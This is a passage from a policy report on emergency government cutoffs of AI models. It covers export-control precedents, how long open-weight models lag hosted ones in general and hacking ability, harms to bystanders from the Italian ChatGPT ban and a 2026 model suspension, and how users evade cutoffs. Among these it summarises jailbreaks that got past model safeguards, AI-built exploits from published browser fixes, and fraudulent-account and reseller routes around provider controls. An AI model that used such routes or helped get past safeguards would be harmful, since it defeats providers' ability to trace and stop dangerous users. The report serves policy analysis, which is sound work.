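Despite Huawei's recovery, the order set the company back several years and took away most of its phone business abroad. The chip in the Mate 60 Pro used a generation of technology that TSMC had introduced five years earlier, and Huawei's consumer business was still well below its 2020 size. China as a whole also remains short of computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its share of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 at about 10%, against 72% for the United States, although that reflects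 wider chip controls as well as those on Huawei. The order also gave Huawei a reason to build technology that American officials could not later cut off.

### Chip-design software for China

In late May 2025 BIS sent "is informed" letters, the tool Lutnick used a year later, to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. These companies dominate the market for electronic design automation, the software engineers use to design chips. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that Cadence's letter required a licence if any party to a deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Synopsys (2025) received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts the same day.

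BIS cancelled the letters on 2 July, 40 days after the date on Cadence's letter and 34 days after Synopsys received its letter. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the cancellation took effect immediately, and Cadence began restoring access for its Chinese customers.

BIS had justified the letters by the risk that the software would help the Chinese military. Nothing suggests that this risk shrank in those weeks, but the state of trade negotiations had changed. In those talks, Washington wanted China to resume exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and motors. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, thought the ban looked more like a negotiating tactic, because a lasting ban would have been so disruptive. The ban may have worked as a way to get concessions, but as a security measure it gained about five weeks, much less time than it takes to design a chip.

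The commercial effects outlasted the letters. In September 2025 Synopsys reported disappointing results and said the restrictions had disrupted the start of new chip designs in China. The episode also gave Chinese companies a reason to try domestic design software, even though it was weaker.

### Western software in Russia

Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Adobe stopped new sales in Russia within days or weeks of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, mostly before governments ordered it. The EU banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian companies in December 2023, with a transition period until 20 March 2024. A similar American rule, which covered cloud services for such software, took effect in September 2024.

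Russian customers lost hosted services when the providers closed their accounts. Software installed on their own computers mostly kept running, without official support and often without updates. Many large companies had spent years adapting SAP's software to their factories and accounting, and they went on using it with help from local engineers.

Pirated copies replaced some of the withdrawn software. The newspaper Kommersant reported in mid-2022 that Russian web searches for pirated Microsoft software had risen by 80% to 250% since March. Searches are only weak evidence of installation, and piracy was already common in Russia. But an unlicensed copy of Windows is a good substitute for a licensed one, unlike most replacements.

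Russia's domestic software industry grew quickly from a small base. Revenue at Astra Group, which sells a Russian version of the Linux operating system, more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, to about 17 billion roubles. President Putin helped by ordering state bodies to stop using foreign software in critical infrastructure from the start of 2025. Complicated industrial programs were harder to replace, and by 2025 officials were planning to give many operators until 2028 to switch.

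Unlike the bans on ZTE and chip-design software, the software cutoff in Russia did not end in a quick deal. It raised Russian companies' costs and left them with ageing software, but they kept working with the copies they already had while Russian developers worked on replacements.

### How much time can an AI cutoff gain?

Customers can't stockpile or pirate a hosted model, so they lose it completely as soon as the provider stops serving it. A cutoff would therefore have a stronger initial effect than the one in Russia, but it may weaken sooner because replacements for AI models arrive much faster. Huawei needed about three years to replace TSMC's chips with inferior Chinese ones, whereas open-weight models have recently matched leading hosted models within months.

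Let *D* be the number of days an order stays in force, and *S* the number of days until the people it is meant to stop can get an equally capable substitute without effective safeguards. The order can then gain at most:

time gained ≤ the smaller of *D* and *S*

If an order lasts 90 days but a substitute appears after 60, the last 30 days harm customers and gain nothing. If the order lasts only 20 days, it delays access to the model's capabilities by only 20 days, even though a substitute would take 60, because the original model returns first.

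*S* also depends on the model's age. Suppose open-weight models take 120 days to match a new hosted model. An order three days after launch leaves 117 days before the substitute arrives, but an order 100 days after launch leaves only 20. Emergency withdrawal is therefore most useful for new models, which officials and testers know the least about.

The delay is useful only if somebody repairs the fault in the meantime. The provider may have to fix a safeguard, or other companies may have to fix software that attackers could break into. If the repair takes longer than the order lasts, the model returns before the fault is fixed. If it takes longer than *S*, attackers can use the substitute against systems that are still vulnerable.

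A security fix protects users only once they install it, and until then a published fix can show attackers where to look. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published before users received them in an update. The model turned those fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises.

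### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of *S* usually start from how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, up from the three months it had found for 2023 to late 2025. The gap rose to six months if an open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

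Epoch AI warned that its method may understate the gap, partly because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, supports this, finding a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

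Among more recent releases, the lag between open-weight and hosted models depends heavily on the model chosen. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each open-weight release and the first hosted model with the same score on a combined index. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December, when it matched Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo, so an open-weight model had reached Fable 5's general level by 4 November at the latest, 145 days after the June order.

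However, a model's general scores are a poor guide to its hacking ability. In June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had impressed Silicon Valley by matching Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was weaker than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks, though it was probably the best open-weight model for them when it was released.

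Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, where a complete break-in required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

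The simulated network had no one defending it, so these results do not show what either model could do to a well-protected company. AISI also warned that its figures are not a forecast of how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Later evidence suggests they matched at least part of that jump within months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, concluded that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a cheap rival, but its conclusion is compatible with Barry's *Open-weight AI models are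 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, which found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier.

In practice, all these lags are upper limits on *S*, because attackers could also use another company's hosted model without waiting for a weight release if that model had weaker safeguards.

### The June order under both accounts

The June order lasted 18 days, so *D* is known. The two sides disagreed about *S* because they disagreed about which capability the order withheld.

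On Anthropic's account, other models could already do everything that Amazon's method exposed, so *S* was zero and the order achieved nothing, however long it lasted.

The government worried that a worse jailbreak might release the abilities behind the safeguards. How long those abilities would have stayed out of reach depends on the standard used. GLM-5.3 appeared to reach the lower standard, Mythos Preview's level, about two months after the order. If the standard is Mythos 5's own level, Barry's lag of six to seven months suggests that open-weight models would reach it between early December 2026 and early January 2027. This estimate assumes that they catch up at the same rate as with earlier models, which AISI's warning makes uncertain.

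| Capability the order withheld | Days from the order to a substitute (*S*) | Days the order lasted (*D*) | Most it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Amazon's method exposed (Anthropic's account) | 0 | 18 | 0 days |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability (government's account, lower bar) | About 63 | 18 | 18 days |
| Mythos 5's hacking ability (government's account, higher bar) | About 180 to 210 | 18 | 18 days |

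On the government's account, the order ended long before a substitute appeared and could gain at most 18 days, whichever bar is right.

Whether those days were useful depends on the fix. David Sacks said in June that the administration thought the problem was easy to resolve (Tom's Hardware (2026)), and Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique almost every time. If that technique was dangerous, the order kept attackers from using it until the fix was ready. The fix could then keep protecting people after Fable 5 returned, until attackers could get the same ability from another model. That was about 45 more days on the lower bar and five or six months on the higher one.

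But officials feared jailbreaks that nobody had found yet, and a classifier aimed at one known technique does little about those. The commitments Anthropic made in return for lifting the controls, including continuous monitoring and earlier government testing, are more relevant to that fear. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Lutnick's letter cited the company's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks". Like ZTE's ban, the order ended with a settlement meant to outlast it. Anthropic might have agreed to some of these terms without a shutdown, since it was already working with federal testers.

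The order also slowed the repair of software flaws. Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing had helped trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, which would give them a head start before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. Those defenders lost part of that head start when they went without Mythos 5 for two weeks or more. On the lower bar, they had only about nine weeks left when the order came, so even the organisations that Lutnick cleared first spent more than a fifth of that time without their best tool.

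## What harm do sudden cutoffs do to people who were not the target?

The June order cut off cyber defenders and many other people officials did not want to stop. The best evidence of what bystanders lose comes from Italy, which cut off ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. Most measured losses, there and in later interruptions, were small and brief. But researchers have mainly studied programmers, who could write code themselves or switch to another model.

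### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority also saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records its further objection that ChatGPT did not check users' ages and could give children unsuitable answers.

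Italy's order took effect immediately and came as a surprise. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found no earlier press article suggesting a ban was coming (*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, 2023). OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, though he thought it was following all privacy laws (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023).

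On 12 April the authority published its terms for lifting the ban, in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data, ask users their age, and let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data. It also had to let them correct or delete false information about themselves. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. It had until 30 September to introduce a stronger age check, so Italians regained access before the company had met all the terms.

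In November 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court reasoned that Ireland's regulator had become OpenAI's lead authority by the time of the fine and should have taken over the case. That reasoning does not undermine the 2023 ban, because the Irish regulator took on this role only in February 2024.

### What Italian programmers lost

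Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), two economists at Monash University, published the first estimate in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while the ban was still in force. They compared GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria and France on the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban and the first Monday and Tuesday after it began. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% on the first two weekdays of the ban and then recovered.

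That figure covers only software releases (finished versions that other people can download) by users who listed an employer or another organisation. These users published a release on about 2.4% of days, and the ban cut this by about half. The economists found no significant effect on the same users' everyday code changes, or on any measure for users who listed no organisation.

A larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced this one. It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered the four working days before and after the ban began. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that other people file on a project. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two working days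 of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and the economists suggest that beginners had been losing time on mistakes they could not spot, or that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers all of Italy's ban, plus the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after. The researchers started with 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal and matched Italians with similar users in the other two countries. Italians' output, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell 6.4% during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for this is weaker.

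For beginners, Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite of Kreitmeir and Raschky's result. The newest quarter of users produced 15.2% less during the ban and had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Their longer study period does not explain the difference, because the largest overall fall came in the first week. The studies' different definitions of beginners do not fully explain it either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, which would include nearly all of the newest quarter.

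Both studies cover only public projects, and neither had data on who had used ChatGPT. Many of the Italians in the data probably never had, and others got around the block, so the loss for a regular user who obeyed it may have been larger than average. For Italian programmers as a group, the evidence points to a fall of between 0% and 10%, but it does not settle whether beginners gained or lost.

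### What happened to share prices

To measure the ban's effect on the stock market, Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 Italian companies with 228 others in the European Union and the United Kingdom by industry, size and profitability. They also compared industries in which ChatGPT could do many of the workers' tasks, such as information and professional services, with less exposed ones. During the ban, the more exposed Italian companies' shares did about 9% worse than expected from these comparisons. Smaller and younger companies also did worse than larger and older ones, but the Italian market as a whole did not react significantly.

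Four weeks without ChatGPT can't by itself explain a 9% loss of value. If a company valued at 15 times its yearly profit earned nothing for four weeks, it would lose about a thirteenth of that profit, or 0.5% of its value. Investors must have expected longer restrictions, or something else must have pushed these shares down. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban damaged confidence in the long-term prospects of such companies in Italy, since the shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The measure of exposure is also indirect, because it is based on a company's industry and not on whether its staff used ChatGPT.

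Their evidence on financial analysts is more direct. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts elsewhere who followed the same Italian companies, so news about a company affected both groups. The analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast. A later version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that forecasts also became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened, which raised the cost of trading for investors who may never have used ChatGPT.

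### Outages and the June 2026 suspension

Researchers can also learn from technical outages, which take a model away at a time its users did not choose. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages to study students' work. Submitting ChatGPT-like answers raised students' grades on those questions but slightly lowered their grades on later ones. A student who loses the model may therefore get a lower grade that week but learn slightly more.

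*AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, found that automated cryptocurrency trading programs already in operation kept trading within a few percent of their usual rate when an AI provider went down. A programmer may have used a model to write such a program, but the finished program may not need the model to run.

The June 2026 suspension gave researchers a longer interruption to study. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that developers merged into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 1.4 points lower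 to 4.3 points higher.

Most of the affected developers switched models. Of their pull requests that named a Claude model during the suspension, about 75% named Opus 4.8. They each opened 5.0 pull requests a day, including those made without Claude, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's launch. In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, 27% of the pull requests in the study named it, down from 82% before the shutdown.

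However, Hua's measure could easily miss a real loss. These developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests, so a better model could not have raised that rate much. In a sample that Hua checked, the person who submitted a change also merged it 95% of the time, so a merge shows that the developer was satisfied but is weak evidence of the code's quality. Most of the developers also hadn't had time to build their work around Fable 5.

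### Why a later cutoff could do more harm

The Italian ban did not affect much of the AI that businesses used. GitHub Copilot, for example, ran on OpenAI's technology and kept working. People mostly used ChatGPT by typing a question and copying the answer, so when it disappeared they could go back to doing the task as they had a few months earlier.

Businesses now also hand whole tasks to AI agents. Hua cites a dataset of almost 7.7 million public pull requests from six coding agents as of the end of March 2026, including nearly 1.6 million from Claude Code. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that in 77% of business use through its programming interface, users handed tasks over rather than working through them with the model. These figures measure how much people use agents rather than how much they depend on them, but a company that has moved its staff to other work may no longer have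 anyone who can take over if the agents are cut off.

Unlike the trading programs in *AIDA*, an agent that handles invoices needs a new answer from the model for every invoice, so it stops when the model does. If it stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, a second agent that restarts the task could pay the supplier again.

A short interruption can leave a backlog that takes much longer to clear. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day and normally uses an agent to process them. Without the agent, its staff can handle 2,000 a day, so after 18 days 144,000 claims are waiting. If the insurer can then process 12,000 a day, 2,000 more than arrive, it needs another 72 days to catch up. If a backup model let it handle 9,000 claims a day during the cutoff, the backlog would be 18,000 and would clear in nine days.

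The failure of deeply embedded software can be expensive. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. A provider can restore a hosted model more easily than technicians can repair millions of computers, but only if the government allows it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls an order like the one in June a "legally required withdrawal that the provider cannot fix".

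### Critical services and their backups

In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% said they used AI, and a third of the uses they reported relied on AI from other companies. Only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates most business AI agents, so firms probably rely more on outside suppliers now.

Since January 2025, the EU has required financial firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. In November 2025, European regulators named 19 suppliers as critical to the whole industry. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A bank that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon may therefore have a plan for losing Amazon's cloud but not for losing Claude alone.

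In health care, the American Medical Association found that 66% of the doctors it surveyed in 2024 used some form of AI, up from 38% a year earlier. Much of this use was for paperwork, which doctors can still do by hand. Clinical skills may be harder to recover. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they examined patients without it, they found them in 22.4%. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed, and the tool was specialised image software rather than a general model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that staff can always return to their old standard.

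A backup model helps least when the work depends on the lost model's special abilities, as the defenders who lost Mythos 5 found. A customer choosing a backup also has to consider who could withdraw it. An older model from the same provider helps if the order names one model, but not if the government bars the whole company, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A model hosted by a rival may be subject to the same government. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems, and that China could restrict its companies' future models. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines avoids both problems, though it may be less capable and the customer has to maintain it.

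### When users are attached to a model

Some losses are unrelated to work. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. The company made this decision itself, and the replacement was better by most technical measures, but many users protested that they had lost a companion with a familiar personality. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and called the sudden removal a mistake.

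The protest became a lasting movement called Keep4o, which *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines. The angriest users are the most likely to post, so the protest is evidence that some people were distressed, but not of how many or for how long. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be over a million people.

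A backup model may not help people who use an AI companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) distinguishes withdrawing a companion from changing the model behind it, but notes that users recognise a companion partly by how the model behaves. If a provider sends their messages to an older model, users can still get an answer but may feel they are talking to someone else.

Withdrawal could also protect some of the people it upsets. Families have sued OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4o encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. A provider that fears such harm can reduce access in stages. Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day and later ended their open-ended chats. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice when it finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A government trying to stop an attack under way can't give that much notice, but it could let the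 provider warn users and direct them to support.

### Delays, lasting losses and the harm prevented

The lasting harm from a sudden cutoff depends less on its length than on what people had to do during it. In the study by Bonabi and colleagues, Italian programmers' output returned to its usual level after the ban but did not rise above it, so a month later they had not made up the lost work. A 6.4% loss over four weeks comes to about 1.3 working days for each programmer, which is minor for most of them. But a start-up that misses a funding deadline may not get another chance, and neither may a patient whose diagnosis comes too late.

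The Italian ban led OpenAI to give people more control over their data, including some people outside Italy. But regulators in France, Spain and Germany opened investigations that April without blocking access, so Italy might have won some of the same changes more slowly and with less harm to users.

An emergency order has to prevent much more harm than it causes, and officials can only estimate the chance that it will. Suppose criminals might use a model for an attack that would cost $20 billion, and officials are considering an 18-day shutdown. The table shows how much the shutdown would have to lower the chance of the attack to be worthwhile, using invented figures for the loss to innocent users.

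| Model | Innocent users | Loss per user per day | Total loss | Required fall in the chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, with a good backup | 10 million | $0.20 | $36 million | 0.18 percentage points |
| New, with a poor backup | 10 million | $2 | $360 million | 1.8 percentage points |
| Built into many businesses | 100 million | $20 | $36 billion | Never worthwhile |

For ordinary programmers, Fable 5 was probably close to the first row. On these figures, a fairly small reduction in risk could justify withdrawing it three days after launch. A few years later, the same order against a model that companies had built into their daily operations could do more harm than the attack it was meant to prevent.

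The calculation treats every dollar of loss alike and leaves out deaths and distress. It also assumes that officials must cut off everyone. They could avoid some of the worst harm by exempting hospitals and other critical services, if they could do so without helping the attackers. They would need to know in advance which services depend on the model and have no working backup.

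## How do users get around a cutoff?

People can get around a cutoff by making their connection appear to come from another country, using a false or borrowed account, buying access through a reseller, or moving to another model.

Nobody has a full count of how many people do each of these, because evaders try not to be noticed. Researchers have relied on indirect signs such as web searches, writing style and public posts, which suggest that many people give up or switch to something else, while a determined minority keeps its access.

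### Italians looking for a way back to ChatGPT

When OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses in spring 2023, the obvious way for users to regain access was a VPN. In their first study of the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian search data with data from other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of VPN searches was 52 points higher in Italy than expected from that comparison. The index measures interest relative to other searches on a scale from 0 to 100, not the share of people searching. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week.

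The economists could not get daily figures on actual VPN use, so they measured use of Tor instead, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The number of Italians using Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognise, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italian searches for VPNs rose during the ban and fell back once it ended. People probably wanted VPNs to reach ChatGPT, but search data doesn't measure how many got through. In their later study, Kreitmeir and Raschky noted that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so people may have used them mainly at home. They also thought experienced programmers might be better than beginners at getting around the ban.

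### ChatGPT in scientific papers from China

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, used scientific papers to find out whether people there used it anyway. They asked ChatGPT to polish abstracts that scientists had written before it existed, then trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals. This was easier because early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers then ran the program on preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them.

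By August 2023 the program flagged about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries where ChatGPT was legal. It also flagged 2% to 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT's launch, probably in error, but these errors were about as common in both groups of countries, so they cannot explain the gap. Chinese chatbots cannot explain much of it either, because the first major one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, did not open to the public until 31 August.

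In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the study found no significant difference in use between countries with and without legal access. Over the whole period to March 2024, use was higher in the restricted countries, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and by 2.2 points in a sample of preprints mostly from fields such as computing and physics.

The method has several weaknesses, most of which Bao and colleagues acknowledge. They could only infer ChatGPT use from wording. Their instructions for polishing the abstracts may not match what scientists typed. Scientists with legal access may also have used ChatGPT more for other tasks, such as writing code, which would not show up in an abstract.

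It is also hard to separate the effect of the restriction from differences in demand. Chinese scientists often have to publish in a foreign language, so they may want ChatGPT's help more than Americans do. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted ones. But demand could differ between China and South Korea too, and China never had a period of legal access to compare with. The study is therefore good evidence that many scientists got around the restriction, but much weaker evidence that it had no effect. Polishing an abstract also takes only a few minutes, so a scientist could do it on a colleague's account without needing reliable access.

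### False accounts and resellers

Anthropic tries harder than most providers to keep Chinese users out. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that since September 2025 the company has refused to serve any firm more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the firm operates. In April 2026 it began asking some users for an official photo ID and a live selfie.

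These measures have not ended the market. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, of which MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

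The accounts in these campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by looking at many accounts together and seeing similar requests aimed at the same few abilities. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

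These figures come from the records of Anthropic, which competes with the three laboratories and supports export controls against China. The laboratories had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. The number of false accounts could be higher, because Anthropic could count only the ones it caught.

Qian describes the customers of these resellers as students, professors, programmers and hobbyists who pay 70% to 90% less than Anthropic's official prices. Most are not trying to copy a model. Many small businesses divide the work, so closing one does little damage to the rest. In autumn 2026 an occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) relays reports that two larger companies, Ant Group and ByteDance,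 reached Claude through foreign entities and cloud services.

Some buyers who go through unofficial resellers get a different model from the one advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of various companies' models, whose services appeared in 187 research papers, mostly by authors in places such as China. The researchers tested 24 connections at three of the resellers, and 11 failed a check of whether the model was the one advertised. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly on a medical test when they reached it through Google, but about 37% through the resellers. Counting resellers' sales therefore overstates how many people reach the blocked model.

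### People who switch instead

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its programming interface from 9 July. ChatGPT was already unavailable there, but GZERO Media reported that developers had used the interface to get around this and that some start-ups had built products on it. Chinese competitors immediately tried to win these customers. According to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, Baidu and Zhipu AI each offered 50 million free tokens. SenseTime offered the same amount, plus staff to help customers move (Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*).

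DIGITIMES reported that developers in China could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud or through less stable servers abroad. The free offers show that Chinese companies expected many developers to switch, but there is no good count of how many did. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models that gained users after the June 2026 shutdown. But programmers in China told WIRED in 2026 that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. A substitute seems to satisfy people who need an adequate model, but those who want the best one keep looking for ways to access it.

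Brazil's ban on the social network X is the best-measured case of users choosing between evading a block and leaving the service. On 30 August 2024 the Supreme Court ordered internet carriers to block X, which had refused to appoint a legal representative in the country. About 40 million people lost access for 39 days. Justice Alexandre de Moraes also threatened to fine anyone who used a VPN to reach X about $9,000 a day, according to PBS's *Brazilians turn to new digital outlets after ban of Musk's X* (2024).

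FGV Comunicação Rio's *Após queda no volume de postagens* found that posts about Brazilian politics fell by more than three-quarters, from 616,000 a day in the month before the ban to 140,000 a day in its first week. The remaining posts came from an average of 82,000 active accounts, and some may have come from Brazilians abroad.

Many people moved to other networks. Bluesky, a small competitor, gained 2.6 million users within days, 85% of them Brazilian (Brazil Reports' *With X blocked, Brazilians flock to other platforms like Bluesky*). That is about one new Brazilian account for every 18 Brazilians who had used X. Others went to Meta's Threads, which did not publish figures. Google searches for Bluesky overtook searches for "VPN". vpnMentor's *Up to 1600% VPN Demand Surge in Brazil After X Ban* reported a huge rise in VPN demand, but the site reviews VPNs, and a percentage increase does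 not show how many people used one.

Ventura, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, followed 7,471 politically engaged users of X and found that during Brazil's ban, right-leaning users were 5.8 times as active as left-leaning ones, after allowing for their usual activity. The Brazilian right saw the ban as censorship, so defying it was also a political statement. Of the users in the study, 9% never came back to X.

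### Does evasion defeat the purpose?

How much workarounds matter depends on whom the order is meant to stop. Italy wanted to protect ordinary people's personal data, and a block that most of them respected would largely achieve that. An order against hackers has to stop a few skilled people with a strong reason to get through.

Suppose a country blocks a model with a million users, 100 of whom are criminals. The block stops 90% of ordinary users but only 10% of the criminals. Total use falls by about 90%, but 90 of the 100 criminals still use the model. The evidence from Italy and Brazil mostly measures total use, so we can learn little from it about how well a block would work against attackers.

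Closing false accounts works better against distillation, which creates enough traffic for the provider to find a pattern in it, than against misuse on a smaller scale. Someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers may need only a few hundred exchanges, which could come from a single account.

Ordinary users who evade a block can also make attackers harder to find. When thousands of students and programmers use the same reseller, the provider sees requests from the reseller's accounts and cannot tell who sent them. Qian argues that this undermines safety monitoring, because the provider can no longer trace dangerous requests to a real person or be sure that closing an account keeps that person out. If a country block creates a large reseller market, the provider may know less about its most dangerous users than it did before the block.

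A criminal who uses a reseller to evade a cutoff still takes risks. The reseller can read every message, substitute a weaker model or shut down without warning, and four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified have closed. These risks might disrupt a long attack that depends on one model working reliably. But a skilled attacker can test whether a model is good enough and try another reseller if it isn't, so the risks are more likely to delay the attack than to prevent it.

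### Why a shutdown at the provider leaves less room

A national block leaves the provider's servers running, so users can still reach them by connecting through another country. A block can also fail if the provider does not cooperate. In September 2024 X, which Brazil had blocked, changed network providers and briefly became available there again without a VPN. X called this "inadvertent", according to the Irish Examiner's *Musk's X skirts Brazil ban and returns to some users*.

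When a provider itself blocks a country, it can check accounts and payments as well as locations, but it still has to serve customers elsewhere. Users in the blocked country can therefore get in through false accounts or resellers. Neither method works if the provider shuts the model down for everyone, because a reseller only passes requests to the provider and has no copy of the model.

| Way around | Carriers block the service in one country | The provider blocks one country | The provider shuts the model down for everyone |
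|---|---|---|---|
| Appearing to be in another country | Usually works | Works if the account passes other checks | Fails |
| False or borrowed account | Helps only with a connection from abroad | Works until the provider closes the account | Fails |
| Reseller | Works if people can reach the reseller | Works while the reseller has accounts | Fails |
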